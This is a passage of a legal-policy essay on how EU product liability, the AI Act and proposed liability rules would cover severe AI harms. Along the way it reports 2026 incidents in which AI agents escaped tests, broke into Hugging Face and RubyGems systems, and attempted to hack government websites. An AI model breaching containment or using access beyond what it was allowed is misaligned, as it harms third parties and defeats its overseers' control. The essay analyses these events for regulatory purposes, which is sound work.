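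There is some evidence of this kind of change. After withdrawing the overly agreeable GPT-4o, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that problems such as deception could block a release even when standard tests looked good. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance to its pre-release tests for new models. However, the May announcement came before the death claims against the company. It is evidence that a minor failure can improve general procedures, but not that liability prompted the change.

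Many of the other fixes would do little to prevent a disaster. Parental controls and bans on minors would not stop an adult terrorist or an AI agent breaking into a hospital's network. A detector trained to spot despair may miss an attacker who asks calm, technical questions from several accounts. Monitoring a chatbot's conversations would not reveal what an unreleased model does in a laboratory test, as in the Hugging Face incident.

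Frequent claims could even draw attention away from rare dangers. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that people rewarded only for easily measured work will neglect other tasks that compete for their time. A safety team has limited engineers and computing power. If lawyers ask it about suicides every week and nobody sues over pathogens, managers may move people from biology to mental health. A developer can hire more staff, but experts in biological weapons are scarce.

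Courts and insurers also learn much faster from frequent injuries than from rare catastrophes. If a chatbot contributes to 200 serious injuries a year and a new safeguard halves them, the improvement will probably be clear within a year. But if a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and a safeguard halves that, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe rises only from about 90% to 95%. A decade without one would therefore be almost no evidence that the safeguard worked, and an insurer could not use it to decide who deserves a lower premium.

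The dates of the main safety frameworks suggest that developers addressed catastrophic risks for reasons other than injury lawsuits. Anthropic published its first policy on catastrophic risks in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its framework that December, ten months before Garcia sued. OpenAI's 2025 version defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Individual users' suicides fall outside that definition, so the company addresses them through other policies. Lawsuits over such deaths could improve those policies without changing the framework.

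The American state suits are beginning to connect everyday injuries with severe harm. Florida cites OpenAI's own warnings about human extinction to argue that the danger outweighs ChatGPT's benefits. Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, and some states want to restrict self-improving models unless developers can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). In September 2026, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Its evidence included the Hugging Face break-in and attempts by agents to hack US government websites, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

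If a court granted that request, a lawsuit over injuries to consumers would directly affect frontier model development. But a family in Cologne could not use the directive to make a developer change how it tests agents.

Everyday cases could still help the victims of a later disaster by settling points of law. If the Court of Justice decided in the Cologne case that a chatbot's answers can make it a defective product, victims' families could rely on that ruling after a biological attack. A developer that won such a case could likewise rely on the ruling later. OpenAI's defence to the Florida State University suits, that it is not responsible for a user's crime, would apply equally well to a mass-casualty case.

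Developers have some control over which cases reach a judgment. The American legal scholar Marc Galanter observed in 1974 that organisations that are often in court can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight those likely to produce a favourable rule. Garcia's case ended in a settlement after the judge accepted that a chatbot app could be a product, so no appeal court reviewed that ruling. If developers in Europe settle the cases they expect to lose, the first victims of a disaster may have few judgments to cite, even after years of lawsuits over everyday injuries.

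## What safety regulation and other liability rules would add

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can question a frontier developer, test its model and order changes before anyone has been injured and has a claim. Bertolini's study for the European Parliament found that safety rules of this kind influence manufacturers more than product liability does, so the value of the directive depends partly on how much the AI Act already achieves.

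### What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations).

Under *Article 55* of the Act, developers' evaluations of these models must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers must mitigate systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must also protect the model and the computers it runs on from cyberattacks. This helps prevent theft, for which a developer can usually avoid liability under the directive.

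EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and chemical incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks that developers must address. The AI Act's legal definition of these risks also covers harm to public security and to society as a whole. A developer therefore has to consider business closures and corrupted election counts, although nobody could claim compensation for them under the directive.

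The Act is less clear about how much precaution is enough. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, developers write their own criteria for which systemic risks are acceptable. The AI Office must then judge whether those criteria are strict enough, much as a court must decide how much safety the public may expect.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

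OpenAI and Anthropic then had to answer questions about their models' break-ins at other organisations. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The AI Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what each company had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Meta had reportedly received questions about its compliance too.

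The directive gives developers little reason to reveal failures that injured nobody, so demanding that they report every failure could fill an important gap. But this would work only if the AI Office could find out when a developer leaves something out. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

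The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission must show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so these fines depend on fault, unlike claims under the directive. It can also fine a developer that does not properly answer a request for information.

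A fine can matter more than liability because it can be imposed without a disaster. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €40 billion leaves out a safeguard, and this creates a 0.1% yearly chance of the pathogen attack described earlier. Victims could claim €7 billion. If their claims have a 30% chance of success and payment is discounted for an eight-year delay, the developer's expected liability is about €1.1 million for each year of risk. The maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. Even if the Commission imposed only a tenth of that and had a 1% chance each year of discovering the breach, the expected fine would be €1.2 million, slightly more than the expected liability.

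However, the maximum fine depends on the developer's turnover, not on how much harm a failure could cause. If the same failure could kill 50,000 people instead of 5,000, the victims' claims would be about ten times as large, but the maximum fine would stay the same. For a start-up with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum would be only €15 million.

The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. If the developer in this example earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, a three-month withdrawal would cost it about €2.5 billion in sales, twice the maximum fine. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could use these powers "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

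The threat of enforcement deters a developer only if the developer believes it. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could respond to a market restriction by saying it had fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggested that regulators could instead restrict a model's internet access until the company had dealt with the safety problem.

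Regulation can also limit lawsuits. Article 55 requires the Commission to keep the information it receives, including trade secrets, confidential. Keeping incident reports unpublished could reduce claims over AI, as it did for medical devices when the FDA left reports unpublished.

### Whether the AI Act covers models in testing

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Another provision excludes testing before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that the July break-in began as a laboratory test and never became a real-world test in the legal sense, because nobody planned for the agents to leave the laboratory.

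The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this view because it lists development as a source of the risks a developer must assess. The Commission's position that OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident also implies that the Act covers some failures during testing. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus on how the AI Office can use its powers over unreleased models. He points out that the Act relies on concepts such as placing on the market, which also limit the directive.

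Whether the research exemption applies may depend on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was already a commercial product when it took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for that model than for the unreleased one. If courts accept the exemption for unreleased models, neither the AI Act nor the directive will give developers much reason to make their most dangerous tests safer.

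### When regulation works better than liability

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, how likely the injurer is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than the government does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Developers know far more than the AI Office about how they trained a model and how people use it, but their advantage is smaller for severe harm. Anthropic doubts that it will always be able to measure how well its models follow human intentions, and governments hold secret information about terrorists and pathogens. The AI Office can also compare incidents at several companies, each of which sees only its own.

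Regulation is better than liability when a company cannot pay for the harm it might do. Fines have the same weakness as damages, since a bankrupt company can pay neither. An order to add a safeguard or withdraw a model works regardless of how much money the developer has, so orders matter more than fines for preventing the largest disasters.

The case for regulation is also stronger when companies can escape being sued for the harm they cause. Shavell expected this to happen when harm is spread over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace to its cause. A company whose networks fail after an attack has no claim under the directive, and people harmed by an attacker who used a downloaded model may never learn which model it was.

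Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to supervise companies that may never cause harm. But only a few companies train frontier models, so a regulator would have few to supervise. If that supervision cost €50 million a year, lowering the yearly chance of a €60 billion attack by just 0.1 percentage points would justify the expense.

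For severe harm, three of Shavell's considerations favour regulation, and liability's usual cost advantage is small. For an injury to one user, liability works better, because the developer can pay and the family can often identify the chatbot. Shavell's analysis allows for using both. A regulator that lacks information can set a minimum standard, and liability can give companies a reason to do more when they know of a danger the regulator has missed. Developers keep this reason under the directive, because complying with the AI Act does not generally protect them from claims.

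### The AI Liability Directive

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. Its draft capped total compensation for deaths and injuries from a single operation of a system at €2 million. If one operation had killed 5,000 people, the cap would have allowed €400 per death.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have kept fault as the basis of liability and made two parts of a claim easier to prove. The Commission proposed the new product liability directive on the same day and intended its strict liability to complement these fault-based rules. It left the question of further strict liability to a review planned for five years after the rules took effect.

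Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down the network of a Rotterdam shipping company, which loses €30 million. Under the proposal, the company would have had to show three things:

1. The developer broke a duty of care whose purpose was to prevent this kind of damage, for example by ignoring a legal requirement to isolate the test.
2. This fault probably influenced what the agent did.
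3. The agent's behaviour caused the shutdown.

The court could then have presumed that the fault caused the agent's behaviour, and the developer could have tried to disprove that link. For an AI system outside the high-risk category, the court would first have had to find that proving the link was excessively difficult for the company.

The presumption did not cover the fault itself. If the developer had isolated the test as carefully as the law required and the agent had still escaped through an unknown flaw, the shipping company would have received nothing. A strict liability rule would have made the developer pay even then.

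The proposal would also have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, even for someone who had not yet sued. If a defendant refused to comply, the court could have presumed that it had broken its duty of care. This would have helped a family investigating a hospital's diagnostic system more than the shipping company, because a frontier model in a cybersecurity test is not normally a high-risk system.

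The proposal also would not have helped much after a biological attack. Its recitals excluded harm caused by a person who had received only information or advice from an AI system and then decided how to act. A terrorist who follows a chatbot's instructions seems to fit that description. The proposal would mainly have helped with harm done by AI agents, including companies' financial losses.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and did so that October. Stanciuc describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Soares reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela later blamed national governments, telling the European Parliament that there was "big reluctance by the Council" and no prospect of an early agreement.

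### The debate of October 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 revived the debate over AI liability. When the Parliament debated global AI governance in Strasbourg on 22 October, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about liability. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive a big mistake and urged the Commission to bring it back. Van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green, argued for her proposed liability act, which would cover testing and development.

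Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, accused Socialists and Greens of living on a different planet. She argued that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook and that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Síkela also pointed to the AI Act and the new product liability directive.

The centre-right was divided. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection system modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory tests before release, incident reports and liability requirements. He has also criticised how the Commission enforces the AI Act, according to Uuk.

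The main argument against relying on the AI Act is that its fines punish developers but do not compensate victims. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, made this argument in an interview before the debate. He also argued that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation when an AI system makes decisions autonomously.

Benifei's point about fines concerns fairness more than prevention. A developer that expects to lose €1 billion has the same reason to be careful whether the money goes to the state or to families. For prevention, a better argument for new liability rules is that the existing ones don't cover certain harms, as Van Sparrentak recognises in demanding that testing be covered. Kokalari's argument is weaker here because parts of the AI Act are not yet in force and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers testing.

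### Altman's framework

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to a Politico report that Stanciuc summarises.

Such a framework could strengthen a developer's incentive to prevent severe harm if it made developers strictly liable to companies as well as people. Hugging Face could then have claimed its losses from OpenAI. The framework could weaken the incentive if it instead protected developers that followed approved procedures, in which case it would resemble the Illinois bill that OpenAI supports. The effect would also depend on who decided whether a model could attack without help, because a developer that made this decision itself would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

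In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, companies that host models, businesses that deploy them and users to secure the systems they control. These are duties to prevent harm, like those in the AI Act. They also spread responsibility well beyond the developer, which could reduce the damages it owes if courts later had to divide the blame.

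### Stricter liability rules

Bertolini's 2025 study recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes high-risk systems mainly by their use. Examples include safety components in critical infrastructure, software for robot-assisted surgery, and tools that sort job applications.

This rule would remove the hardest step for the neighbour injured by a gas leak at a chemical plant, because she would no longer have to prove that the AI agent was defective. The frontier developer might still pay nothing directly if the law made the plant's owner the responsible operator. The owner would then have to recover the cost from the developer through their contract. The rule would also do little about a general-purpose chatbot that helped a terrorist, since most of the uses that make a system high-risk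 are unrelated to whether the model can explain how to make a virus.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Keith Porcaro (2026), a law professor at Duke University, argues for a liability rule based on the danger of the activity. In some American states, anyone who blasts with dynamite or handles nuclear waste pays for the harm they cause, however careful they were, because care cannot remove the danger. Porcaro argues that advanced AI endangers digital infrastructure in a similar way. He suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable for harm from testing or use.

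This would close the gap for unreleased models, because running a dangerous test is an activity whether or not anyone has sold the product. Judges and juries would not have to study AI research to decide which design was reasonable. But Porcaro accepts that his argument might fail in court, since the doctrine traditionally concerns physical harm, not stolen data or lost money. American courts also usually ask whether an activity is in common use, and a developer could point out that using a chatbot is much more common than blasting rock.

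European countries could try something similar, since liability for dangerous activities rests on a ground other than a defect. Article 2050 of Italy's Civil Code already makes anyone who carries out a dangerous activity liable unless they prove that they took every suitable precaution. If an Italian court treated testing an autonomous cyberattack model as a dangerous activity, an injured Italian would not need to show that anyone had placed the model on the market.

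Another option would be to let companies claim compensation. In the earlier example of disabled company networks, the directive covers only €200 million of a €10 billion loss. If companies could claim another €7 billion for lost production and repairs, the developer's expected share of the total loss would rise from 0.3% to about 12%, assuming the same chance of success and the same delay.

Companies' claims could, however, reduce what injured people receive. Suppose a disaster leaves families with claims of €7 billion and companies with claims of €33 billion, and the developer has €20 billion. If all claims ranked equally, each claimant would receive half of what they were owed, and the families would get €3.5 billion less than if the companies had no claims. The law could avoid this by ranking claims for death and injury first.

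The table compares how these rules would apply to three of the cases.

| Rule | Pathogen attack planned with a chatbot | Gas leak caused by an agent in a chemical plant | Test model that shuts down companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directive | Families must prove a defect | Neighbours must prove a defect | No claim for the companies |
| AI Liability Directive | Probably no help | Easier claim if someone was at fault | Easier claim if the developer was at fault |
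| Strict liability for high-risk AI | Probably no claim | Claim without proof of a defect | Probably no claim |
| Abnormally dangerous activities | Uncertain because of the attacker's crime | Possible without proof of a defect | Possible only if courts include financial loss |
| The directive extended to companies | No change for families | No change for neighbours | Still no claim unless it also covered testing |

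A rule for misuse would therefore have to depend on what a model can do, and a rule for escaped test models would have to apply during development and cover financial loss. The Future of Life Institute's proposal of strict liability for catastrophes comes closest to such a rule for misuse.

### The case against stricter liability

Stricter rules could keep useful products off the market, because liability without proof of a defect would give frontier developers more reason than the directive does to avoid risky uses, as DuPont did with medical implants. The rules would apply equally to American, Chinese and European developers that sell in the EU. But a small European company could find it harder than Google would to buy insurance or survive one large award, which supports part of Kokalari's concern about competition.

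Under full strict liability, a developer might also remove a valuable feature because it could not charge for most of the benefits, which is the drawback Ramakrishnan identified for misuse. A regulator could count those benefits and allow the feature with safeguards, but it might not, because officials are more likely to be blamed for an attack than for a vaccine that nobody developed.

This objection is weaker when a model escapes from a test. A break-in at an unrelated company does not benefit users, and the developer can usually isolate the test better without losing the value of the research. Liability for harm from testing would therefore put fewer useful products at risk than liability for every misuse of a model on sale.

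Opponents can also argue that more rules would add uncertainty to law that is already unsettled. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). No court has yet decided how the new directive applies to a frontier model, and another set of rules would raise new disputes about which claims it covers. Waiting for courts to clarify the directive would be sensible if the harms were minor and frequent, but for severe harm it could mean adding the rules only after the kind of disaster they are supposed to prevent.

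Under a strict rule, courts would also no longer have to decide how much safety the public may expect from a chatbot or whether a rare failure counts as a defect. They would still have to decide what caused the harm and which models the rule covers. Legislators could define coverage in advance with a measure such as the AI Act's threshold for training computation, but a smaller model trained more efficiently could fall below the threshold and be just as dangerous.
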